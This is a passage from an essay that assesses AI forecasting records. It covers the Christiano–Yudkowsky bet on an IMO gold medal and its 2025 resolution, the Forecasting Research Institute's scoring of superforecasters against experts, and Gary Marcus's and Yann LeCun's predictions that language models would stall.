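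Yudkowsky also rejected forecasts that date human-level AI by comparison with biology. Ajeya Cotra, the third participant in that conversation, had written the best-known forecast of this kind for Open Philanthropy in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using quantities such as the computation a human brain performs, and then extended trends in prices and spending to estimate when developers could afford it. Yudkowsky objected in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* that brains and AI systems use computation in different ways. He argued that how much an AI needs depends on its design, so the brain is a poor guide, and a smooth trend in computing prices can't show when human-level AI will arrive.

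In Yudkowsky's view, people also can't rule out a new AI ability more than about two years ahead, except in very clear cases. He recalled asking a group of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive thing that AI definitely couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one named a certain level of performance on Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding. AI systems reached that level in the year after the two years ended.

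### The search for a question

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding something to bet on, mainly because their theories differ most about the period just before and after AI overtakes people. Yudkowsky listed events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years, and $10 trillion spent on training one AI model. Christiano didn't expect the first either, and he expected the third only after humanity had faced the main danger from AI. He was willing to bet on growth, and thought there was a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

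They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction too, but found no clean disagreement. Yudkowsky said it would be very hard to find an event in the next five years that he thought 75% likely and Christiano 25%. His theory is generally difficult to test, because someone who believes that particular abilities arrive unpredictably will make few confident forecasts that could prove wrong.

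Results that came in during the argument were a poor substitute for a bet, because nobody had stated probabilities beforehand that could be used to score them. In November 2021, according to a transcript by Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. He thought that the report, if true, falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. Two weeks earlier, he had called a different result an iota of evidence for Christiano.

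Theorem proving came up because Yudkowsky suspected it had a lot of unused potential. He said he wouldn't be surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 and a gold-medal system in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%. Metaculus users then gave about an 8% chance of an AI winning gold by 2025, and their median date was 2039. Yudkowsky doubled their estimate to about 16%. He said hearing Christiano's 1% had probably changed his overall belief, but he thought they should compare the estimates each had reached before deferring to the other.

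Christiano first went up to 4% for the end of 2025. Then he looked through ten years of IMO problems and found them easier for a machine than he remembered. A contestant can sometimes win gold by solving only four of the six problems, and some problems that are hard for people can be solved by brute force. He judged that gold would be unlikely for a very impressive theorem prover in four of the ten years, hard but possible in another four, and plausible in the other two. He raised his probability of gold to 8%, and thought other people's higher estimates had probably influenced him too.

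### The terms and the credit

Christiano's February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes a bet on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the usual time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. A silver or bronze medal would not count in Yudkowsky's favor.

Christiano separately gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, he used problem 3 instead. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this.

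The stake was credit as a forecaster, which Christiano measured in bits, using the logarithmic score in base 2. One bit doubles the odds in favour of one forecaster over the other. Taking the forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%, the credit is:

- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none does, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13, about an eighth of a bit.

A reader who had trusted the two equally would therefore favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 after a gold medal, or Christiano by about 1.1 to 1 without one. Over many questions with these same probabilities, Yudkowsky would score better than Christiano if more than about 12% of the events happened.

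Christiano originally wrote that the winner's weight should change in these proportions. One reader thought a factor of 1.05 for a Yudkowsky win was more reasonable than 2, since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed, moved the claim to a footnote, and added that it would be reasonable not to update much because neither of them had thought carefully about the IMO.

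He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, a very sudden transition to powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. Combined with his 8% forecast for a gold medal by 2025, the second update implies that he thought gold was about 13% likely if a hard takeoff was coming and about 6% likely if not. He therefore considered gold by 2025 improbable even if Yudkowsky was right about takeoff.

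### The results of July 2025

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and reached the silver-medal standard. AlphaProof took days on problems that contestants have hours to solve. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, AlphaProof solved problem 6 with a long, laborious case-by-case proof but failed on the two combinatorics problems. One of those was problem 3, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because problem 6 was algebra.

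Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted detailed terms for conceding the bet on the page of a Manifold prediction market about it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before 15 July and reach the gold threshold counting only complete solutions. It had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. It could generate many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems. If a company graded its own system, he would accept any defensible result. On 12 July the market stood at 45%.

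OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), said an experimental language model had worked under contest conditions, without tools or internet access. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which also wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. The IMO's own coordinators graded Google's proofs.

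OpenAI chose its own graders and disclosed little about its method. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that a contestant who would miss bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold with extra time, or with a team leader who picks the best of several attempts. He declined to comment on results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance. His warning matters for comparing AI systems with students, but it barely affects the bet, because Christiano's terms allowed a system to choose among its own attempts and Google's score didn't depend on OpenAI's graders. The market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation, and Yudkowsky earned his bit.

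Neither system solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem that was the hardest that year under Christiano's rule. He had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at less than 4%, but he earned no credit against Yudkowsky when none did.

The AI systems were lucky in the mix of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one at 50, which his scale labels "brutal". Only one other IMO since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals mainly showed better reliability, since earlier systems had already solved problems at least as hard as these five. This makes the result less impressive as a measure of mathematical ability, but it doesn't excuse Christiano's 8% forecast, because the forecast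 covered four contests and he had said that a system that kept trying would eventually get an easy year.

### Theory or a wider distribution

Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but it was not very good. Yudkowsky gave the event a 16% chance, which scores −2.6 bits now that it has happened, and Christiano gave it 8%, which scores −3.6. A 50% forecast would have scored −1, beating Yudkowsky by more than he beat Christiano.

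Many people gave higher probabilities than Yudkowsky and Christiano at the time. One commenter on Christiano's post intuitively chose 30%. When the Manifold market opened, a trader bet it down from 58% to 40%, still far above both men's forecasts. Another commenter, who took Yudkowsky's side, thought most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian position, but he guessed that most AI academics would agree with him.

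No survey from that time settles who was right about the field, though superforecasters and experts soon answered the question in the 2022 tournament. Some deep-learning researchers were more pessimistic. Wei, who announced OpenAI's gold medal in 2025, recalled that in 2021, as Steinhardt's doctoral student, he had predicted a score of only 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else too optimistic.

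The most informative argument in the comments came from a former jury member of the Romanian Master of Mathematics who had experience setting olympiad problems. He pointed out that juries don't care whether a problem can be solved by brute force that would take a good student many hours. With the right set of problems, such as those of 2015, he thought a specialised AI might score 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve Problem 6, a combinatorics problem. His argument relied on knowledge of how the exam works rather than a theory of takeoff. The 2025 systems did score 35 and miss that kind of problem, although they were language models, not the specialised solvers he had in mind.

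One of the two parts of Yudkowsky's theory is that forecasters can't rule out particular abilities several years ahead. The gold medal supports this part, and Christiano had agreed in advance that a gold would suggest his own error bars were too narrow. But anyone who distrusts confident predictions could hold the same view without believing anything about thresholds or extinction. Yudkowsky got his 16% by doubling a Metaculus forecast, which widened someone else's distribution. To show that wider distributions are better in general, he would also need to avoid giving 16% to too many things that never happen, and one bet can't test that.

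The other part of Yudkowsky's view is that AI crosses thresholds suddenly, without weaker systems having proportionate effects first. The IMO results offer little support for this. The best AI solved four problems in 2024 and five in 2025, so a slightly worse system existed a year before the gold medal, much as Christiano's theory would suggest. Yudkowsky can fairly point out that the sequence he imagined, with shocking headlines one year and gold the next, did happen, just a year late. Both descriptions fit because neither man had said what the path to gold should look like if he was wrong.

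The bet didn't really test Christiano's theory either. His argument for smooth progress applies to crowded and economically important fields, and he had written in 2022 that theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate. His 8% estimate came from judging exam problems by eye, so his loss is evidence against that judgement and only weak evidence against trend extrapolation.

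In a Manifold post before the 2025 contest, Christiano attributed his error to people's tendency to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for a machine. He also blamed adverse selection, because Yudkowsky had picked the topic they disagreed on most, where Christiano was likely to have made an unusually large mistake. Since he had revised his first numbers sharply within a week, without any news about AI, he thought that part of the error was "not really about AI forecasting". This explains his early snap judgement well, but it explains the final 8% less well, since he reached that number after making the correction. He admitted this, and added that public AI progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

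## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, scored three years later

A few months after Christiano set out the terms of the bet, a large group of superforecasters also predicted when an AI system would win gold at the IMO. They did so in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Tetlock was one of the researchers behind it. FRI wanted to know whether people who disagree about dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI could persuade one another, and whether people who forecast short-run questions accurately tend to hold particular views about the long run.

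Unlike Hypermind's traders, the superforecasters in this tournament had qualified through past accuracy. They had earned the label in the Good Judgment Project's competitions, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one of FRI's own write-ups. Experts also answered the same questions over the same months, so the tournament is a much more direct comparison than the 2021 contest.

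### Who took part, and how

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* swaps the two numbers, but FRI's full 2023 report on the tournament lists 32 experts in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, for a total of 80.

FRI recruited the experts through university departments, company laboratories, blogs, Twitter and organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. They are therefore a poor sample of machine-learning researchers, and some probably arrived with a worldview in which AI advances quickly.

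Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most of the others, thought he knew as much about its risks as any expert he dealt with. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he met only a small fraction of the participants, and FRI says the expert group included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories.

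Participants first forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. FRI later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again before submitting new forecasts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. The tournament had 59 questions, and FRI asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 of them. FRI now counts the 59 questions as 172, apparently because it treats each date or part of a question separately.

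The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) offered prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, and for arguments that persuaded other participants. For the most distant questions, which nobody can settle for decades, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting other forecasters' answers. Participants mostly failed to persuade each other, and on the questions where they had disagreed most, FRI found nearly as much disagreement at the end as at the start. McCluskey blamed the number of questions and would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability.

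### What they expected from AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published its scoring that September. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, as reported in FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The benchmark questions asked about 2024. QuALITY, the only benchmark new to this comparison, consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages.

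| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The 9.3% for MATH is a probability calculated from participants' forecasts, not one they entered directly. For questions about quantities, participants typically gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of their distribution. To turn these into a probability, a scorer draws a curve through the five points and finds where the result falls on it.

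Suppose a forecaster's 75th percentile for the best MATH score was 83% and her 95th was 93%, and the best score turned out to be 90%. Since 90 is seven-tenths of the way from 83 to 93, linear interpolation puts it at the 89th percentile, so she gave an 11% chance to a score at least that high. The same method works for dates, where the probability of gold by 2025 is the share of the distribution that falls before the end of that year. But if her 5th percentile is 2028, we know only that she gave gold by 2025 less than a 5% chance. A figure as low as 2.3% may therefore depend partly on the shape the scorer assumes for the tail.

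The exact date also matters, because scores were still rising during 2024. The best MATH result in June was about 90% by Marginal Revolution's informal count, while Barnett's Metaculus question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021) resolved at 94.8%. The AI experts' median forecast was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%, which implies only a little over a 5% chance of a score of 94.8% or more. FRI's 21.4% is much higher, and it may refer to an earlier, lower score. It may also be an average over individuals, which a few people with very wide distributions can raise a lot, so it is not a reliable guide to the chance a typical expert gave.

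The experts did better on all four outcomes. If these were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, which would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four results came from language models, and the same few companies' models set the three benchmark scores. If the correlation between the results is 0.5, which is only a guess, the four carry as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and the odds fall to about 5 to 1, which is still a meaningful advantage.

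It is less clear that the experts forecast badly. If AI results tend to move together, several outcomes that each had a 25% chance can easily all happen. The superforecasters' 9.7% is harder to explain by bad luck, although the same correlation makes that explanation more plausible for them too.

The IMO question also allows a rough comparison with the bet. Under the base-2 logarithmic rule that Christiano used, the experts' 8.6% scores −3.5, almost the same as the −3.6 of Christiano, who lost the bet. The superforecasters have the best measured record in forecasting, but their 2.3% scores −5.4, worse than both Christiano's score and Yudkowsky's −2.6.

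Some of the experts' advantage could have come from private information. One participant, commenting on *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, wrote that he did not forecast on the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. The expert group included people from AI companies, so others may have had similar knowledge and forecast anyway. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if it did, the experts' MMLU result would reflect their contacts in AI labs more than their understanding of AI.

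The groups' forecasts for 2030 were even further apart in relative terms. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, while experts gave it 9%.

### Why the superforecasters were low

Part of the explanation is that the superforecasters missed the news that Minerva had scored 50.3% on MATH on 30 June 2022. Their first-round 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, so they were in effect giving less than a 5% chance that two more years of work would add another five points. Steinhardt thought they hadn't taken Minerva into account, and noted in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* that they may have run out of time. The experts may have seen the news before their first forecasts were due. Steinhardt still thought the episode showed poor intuitions, because a forecaster who expects surprises would have left room for a result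 like Minerva's without having heard of it.

By October the superforecasters had raised their forecasts a lot, and at least one participant had cited the results of Steinhardt's contest in the discussion as a warning not to underestimate progress. The new forecasts were still low. In August 2023 Metaculus users gave about a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile, and about a 50% chance for MMLU. For the experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. Steinhardt provisionally ranked the experts above the superforecasters on that basis, and FRI's scoring two years later produced the same ranking. Not knowing about Minerva explains the low forecasts in the first round, but not why people who had since learned about it were still too cautious.

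Another reason, according to McCluskey, is that many superforecasters saw the latest advances as another round of the hype that had ended in disappointment before. Someone who followed AI through headlines could reasonably see 75 years of exaggerated promises, with human-level AI always about 30 years away. The sceptics also remembered other technologies, such as the internet, that had affected economic growth less than enthusiasts predicted. One person considered it a mystery how an AI could ever understand causality, and McCluskey made some progress with them by pointing to computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of cause and effect. He couldn't get most of the others to look closely enough at the technology to see why he disagreed.

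This scepticism was a use of the outside view, which superforecasters learn to take. Their mistake was the choice of reference class. Grand claims about AI had usually been wrong, but the questions were about test scores, and scores on new language benchmarks had often risen very fast, as Lifland and Evans pointed out after the first Hypermind results. A superforecaster who used those benchmarks as the reference class would have made a higher forecast without believing any of the grand claims.

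Some evidence counts against McCluskey's explanation. FRI's researchers, whom McCluskey quotes in his account reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, concluded that superforecasters' doubts about AI risk did not come mainly from expecting technical progress to slow down. They saw little or no difference between the two groups' forecasts of MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores for 2030. If superforecasters had dismissed the whole field as hype, their forecasts should have been well below the experts' there too. McCluskey inferred that much of the disagreement was about whether good scores indicate general intelligence or come from optimising for narrow tasks. That could explain the groups' different views of the danger, but not the superforecasters' lower forecasts for 2024. Perhaps superforecasters expected the same improvement to take a few years longer, which would fit both sets of forecasts.

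Their forecasts of the inputs to AI progress were also low. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that for the most expensive training run by 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. In 2023 a leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. Superforecasters also expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI used 34% to 91% in its model. For algorithmic progress, meaning how much more developers can get from the same amount of computation, they expected a yearly improvement of 1.2 to 1.6 times, compared with Epoch AI's 1.6 to 4.5. The experts' ranges were only slightly higher than the superforecasters', at 6% to 20% for spending and 1.4 to 1.7 times for algorithms.

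These forecasts can also be compared with those in Cotra's biology-based model, which needed estimates of the same inputs. By 2023, the amount of computation a dollar could buy was already outside the tournament's 90% range, and Cotra's figure was certain to end up more accurate, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. It was not yet clear whose spending forecast would be closer. The tournament's forecast for 2024 was already wrong, but Cotra's forecast for 2025 was much higher than anything developers were then thought to be spending. Her success on hardware prices supports her reading of that trend, but it doesn't test the more controversial part of her model, the comparison between AI and brains.

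### Climate technology and overall accuracy

The experts' advantage disappears when all 38 questions are counted. FRI found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical accuracy. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, and the differences were not statistically significant. In a normal distribution, a gap that size separates the 50th percentile from about the 57th.

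On two of the climate questions, everyone was too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecaster median | Expert median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity ($ per kg) | 4.50 | 3.50 | 7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

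The AI and climate experts both expected more technological progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate, where it was slow. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about technology in their own field, and the AI experts may have been lucky that theirs was about to advance quickly. If so, their success is weaker evidence that they understood AI. But the AI and climate experts were different people, the tournament had only nine climate experts, and the pattern rests on only two quantities. It is a reason for caution about deferring to experts, but hardly enough to establish a general bias.

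On the climate questions, superforecasters overestimated carbon capture about thirtyfold, which also counts against the idea that they expect too little of every new technology. They would have done much better on these questions if they had assumed that new technology always disappoints.

The two groups' overall parity does not imply that they would be equally accurate on AI. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and others concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The Forecasting Research Institute noted in its review of the tournament's design that experts and superforecasters had agreed on many of the short-run questions. Identical forecasts get identical scores whatever happens, so those questions make the groups' overall scores more similar. The four AI results are better evidence than the overall average about whom to believe on next year's AI systems, though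 they are few and closely related.

Both groups clearly had some skill. When FRI gave the same questions to educated members of the public, they scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. FRI also found no consistent link between short-run accuracy and estimates of existential risk.

### Two simple rules

FRI then compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat either. This resembles Tetlock's earlier finding that his experts could not match simple extrapolation, although FRI's participants included people chosen for their accuracy.

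The Forecasting Research Institute gives two reasons why the rules did so well. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur, and many others were about quantities that change slowly. Suppose a question asks whether some rare disaster will happen within two years, and it doesn't. On the original Brier score, a forecast of 5% gets 0.005 and a forecast of 1% gets 0.0002, while a rule that always predicts no change gets a perfect zero. The rule gains a small advantage on each such question without using any information about the danger. It would score very badly if a disaster happened, but a set of 38 questions may not include a case where one does.

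AI benchmarks, by contrast, were changing quickly, so the two rules give very different predictions for MATH. In July 2022, the no-change rule would have predicted a score of 50.3% for 2024. Extending Steinhardt's estimate of past progress, 2.9 points a month, would have predicted 100% before the end of 2023. The best score in mid-2024 was about 90%, so the trend was off by about 10 points and the no-change rule by about 40. But the trend depends on the starting date, and before Minerva there was almost no trend to extend.

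The success of the two rules is a reason for both kinds of forecaster not to depart too readily from the recent past. It doesn't show that extrapolation would have beaten the experts on AI, because FRI's result covers questions from every field.

### What the median gained

Combining the forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups would have. The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. In a normal distribution, that is the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. The gap between the best and worst groups was less than a fifth as large.

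The median works because forecasters often err in different directions. If five people give an event 2%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 60%, the median is 8%, and it would still be 8% if the last person had said 95%. An extreme forecast has little influence, whether it comes from a careless mistake or an unusual theory.

That protection is less useful when most people make the same mistake. On the AI questions, most of the error was in one direction, which a median can't correct. A median can also hide the people who were right. Someone who put 60% on a high MATH score in 2022 would have moved the median no more than someone who put 20% on it, as long as both were above the middle. A mean would have given the first person more influence, but it would also have given more influence to the forecasters who were most wrong about carbon capture.

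Combining forecasts improved accuracy, but FRI found only weak evidence that the median forecast beat an assumption of no change, and no clear evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

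## Predictions that language models would stall

Assuming that nothing would change worked well on most of the tournament's questions but would have failed badly on AI benchmarks. Several critics of language models have predicted something close to no change, based on theories about what these models lack. Those theories are worldviews too, so deciding whether to defer to them requires knowing how their dated claims turned out.

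### Two theories of what is missing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and former psychology professor at New York University, set out his theory in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in Nautilus. Deep learning, the method behind language models, trains large neural networks on examples. Marcus describes it as a technique for recognising patterns that works on cases similar to the training examples but often fails on unusual ones. He thinks reliable reasoning also needs symbols, which a program can manipulate by general rules. For example, the rule x = y + 2 gives the right x for every y, even one the program has never seen. He therefore favours "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with rules and explicit knowledge.

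Some of his evidence came from NetHack, a 1987 computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, so players can't memorise the layout. In a competition at the end of 2021, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has a different objection. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Yann LeCun*, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and that this background knowledge is why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. He considered learning by prediction the best available route to intelligence. It already worked for text, because a model can score every word in a dictionary of perhaps 100,000, but a video clip has infinitely many plausible continuations, and nobody knew how to represent those properly. By March 2024,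 LeCun was known for the position that models which generate text piece by piece would not lead to superhuman intelligence, as Fridman put it to him in an interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*.

LeCun's and Marcus's theories conflict. LeCun thinks it quite possible that intelligence is "just statistics" of a particular kind, and Marcus complains that LeCun co-wrote a paper calling for symbol manipulation to be replaced altogether. A robot with no symbolic component that learned housework by watching video would be evidence for LeCun's theory and against Marcus's.

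| Theory | Results it allows | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Higher benchmark scores, fluent text, the correction of any particular error, better hybrid systems | A neural network that becomes reliable in unfamiliar situations through size and data alone |
| LeCun | Success at many difficult tasks that involve language | Human-level understanding of the physical world from text alone |

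Neither theory includes a date, and both are compatible with a lot of progress. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander observed that later models no longer made most of the errors on Marcus's published lists. Marcus agreed that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He had reported, for example, that GPT-3 wrote that a glass of cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it would kill the drinker. He was illustrating a general weakness, not forecasting that language models would keep making that mistake.

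### The wall of 2022

OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models improved predictably as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. In the Nautilus essay, Marcus objected that these "scaling laws" measured how well models predicted words, not how well they comprehended them, and that the pattern might not last. He also thought the field might already be reaching limits, because larger models were improving less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

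Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That is a fair description of most of it, but its warning about present limits was a claim about timing, and it was wrong. Google published Minerva less than four months after the essay, and GPT-4 followed within about a year. Marcus had given a similar warning in an earlier critique, *Deep Learning*, which MIT Technology Review covered in January 2018 in *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype*. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. Substantial progress soon followed each of these warnings.

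His claim about the cause has held up better. Minerva gained more from majority voting than from size, and the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in 2024 relied on additional training by trial and error. In *Review of past predictions*, written at the end of that year, Marcus counted industry insiders' comments about the limits of pure scaling as confirmation. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post, argues instead that reasoning models are still language models with extra training, and that scaling clearly hasn't run out. Both could be right if larger models alone were bringing smaller gains while new training methods brought large ones. But anyone forecasting when AI will be able to do something cares about the combined progress, which did not stall.

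The olympiad results of 2025 are harder to reconcile with Marcus's theory. OpenAI's model solved five new problems without tools, so it did not need a separate symbolic program to check its reasoning. This is evidence against the view that a language model needs external symbolic tools to reason through long, unfamiliar problems. It doesn't refute Marcus's weaker claim that scaling alone is insufficient, because OpenAI disclosed little about its training methods.

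### Marcus's yearly predictions

On Christmas Day 2022, before GPT-4 came out, Marcus published seven predictions about it in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He expected GPT-4 to amaze people but still make foolish errors, reason unreliably and hallucinate (state falsehoods fluently). He also predicted that it would not be AGI and that nobody would have solved the problem of making it follow human values. These five predictions held up well.

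A sixth prediction was that developers would not be able to reliably connect GPT-4's output to other programs, such as a database or a virtual assistant. This was more useful because it concerned something people would try to build. It may have been right about GPT-4, but the limitation didn't last. By May 2026 Marcus was calling Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a real advance and attributing much of the recent progress to language models' use of code interpreters and other tools.

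Marcus's remaining prediction was that within ten years the field would turn from pure scaling towards combining language models with other techniques. Language models' use of tools fits this fairly well. But Marcus also said that trustworthy AI would need new architectures with explicit knowledge and world models at their core, and a language model that runs code is not obviously an example of such an architecture.

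Before GPT-5 came out, he published almost the same essay again, titled *What to expect when you're expecting*, and told readers he had made it by replacing "GPT-4" with "GPT-5". His theory predicted the same faults in both models but gave little idea of how much less often they would occur in the newer one.

Marcus grades his own predictions in public. At the start of 2025 he judged that his main predictions for 2024 had nearly all come true, with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced that December. His prediction that nobody would release a model worthy of the name GPT-5 was literally correct, but it is less impressive if o3 was itself a major advance. He also admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, but it then raised money at a valuation above $150 billion.

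The same post contained 25 predictions for 2025, of which he labelled 17 high confidence, 6 medium and 2 low. He counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, published in December 2025. He gave no count for the others, so readers can't tell from his record whether his labels were well calibrated. The labels also weren't probabilities, so nobody could score them.

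Nine of Marcus's 17 predictions were that an existing situation would continue, for example that hallucinations, reasoning errors and copyright lawsuits would persist. Someone who believed in rapid progress could easily have given each of those a 95% chance, so they barely count in Marcus's favour. Marcus also predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce during the year. One reader pointed out that even 5% would be an enormous change in twelve months, so the prediction was very likely to come true.

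Some of the list was more informative. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any individual human by about the end of 2025, and Marcus publicly offered to bet against him. Marcus and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa had made a similar offer about two years earlier, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022). Musk's forecast failed, and the sceptics deserve credit for rejecting it, though most superforecasters would have rejected it too.

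*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) is an outside attempt to score Marcus. It extracted 2,218 claims from his 474 newsletter posts and used Claude and ChatGPT to check them against evidence up to March 2026. It found that he was right more often than wrong, especially about specific technical faults. However, the graders were language models, whose reliability is part of the dispute, and a high proportion of correct claims doesn't show that the outcomes were hard to predict.

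### Economic effects

The sceptics have a better case on economic effects in 2025. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport recalls that the head of Salesforce had promised a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport found no equivalent of Claude Code outside programming, and he describes ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu. In an older example, Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Marcus noted that by 2022 AI had not replaced a single radiologist.

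Hinton's error is a useful comparison because he understood the technology as well as anyone. He may have overestimated how well AI would read scans, how easily a system that reads scans could replace a radiologist's whole job, or both. Sceptics who expected slow adoption were right here, whether or not they were right about neural networks.

The financial predictions have done worse. In his 2025 list, Marcus predicted with medium confidence that AI companies' valuations could start to fall that year, and in December he predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble. Revenue has since grown quickly. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* noted in 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues were probably already too high for that year to count as a crash. Marcus could still be right that most AI companies lose money, since they can do so even as revenue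 grows.

### What LeCun thought text could not teach

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, Yann LeCun said that language models succeeded at difficult tasks, but that AI systems could not learn to drive in 20 hours, or to clear the table and fill the dishwasher as a ten-year-old does.

These examples concern the speed of learning as well as the final ability. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities, but their developers needed vastly more than 20 hours of driving to train them. Household robots were still poor at the end of 2025, when Marcus described reviews of an early prototype as damning and expected 2026 to bring many demonstrations and few products. LeCun's examples therefore still held then, but he set no date for judging them. Even a robot that filled dishwashers well would not contradict his claim about text if it had also learned from video and physical practice,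 which developers use to train robots.

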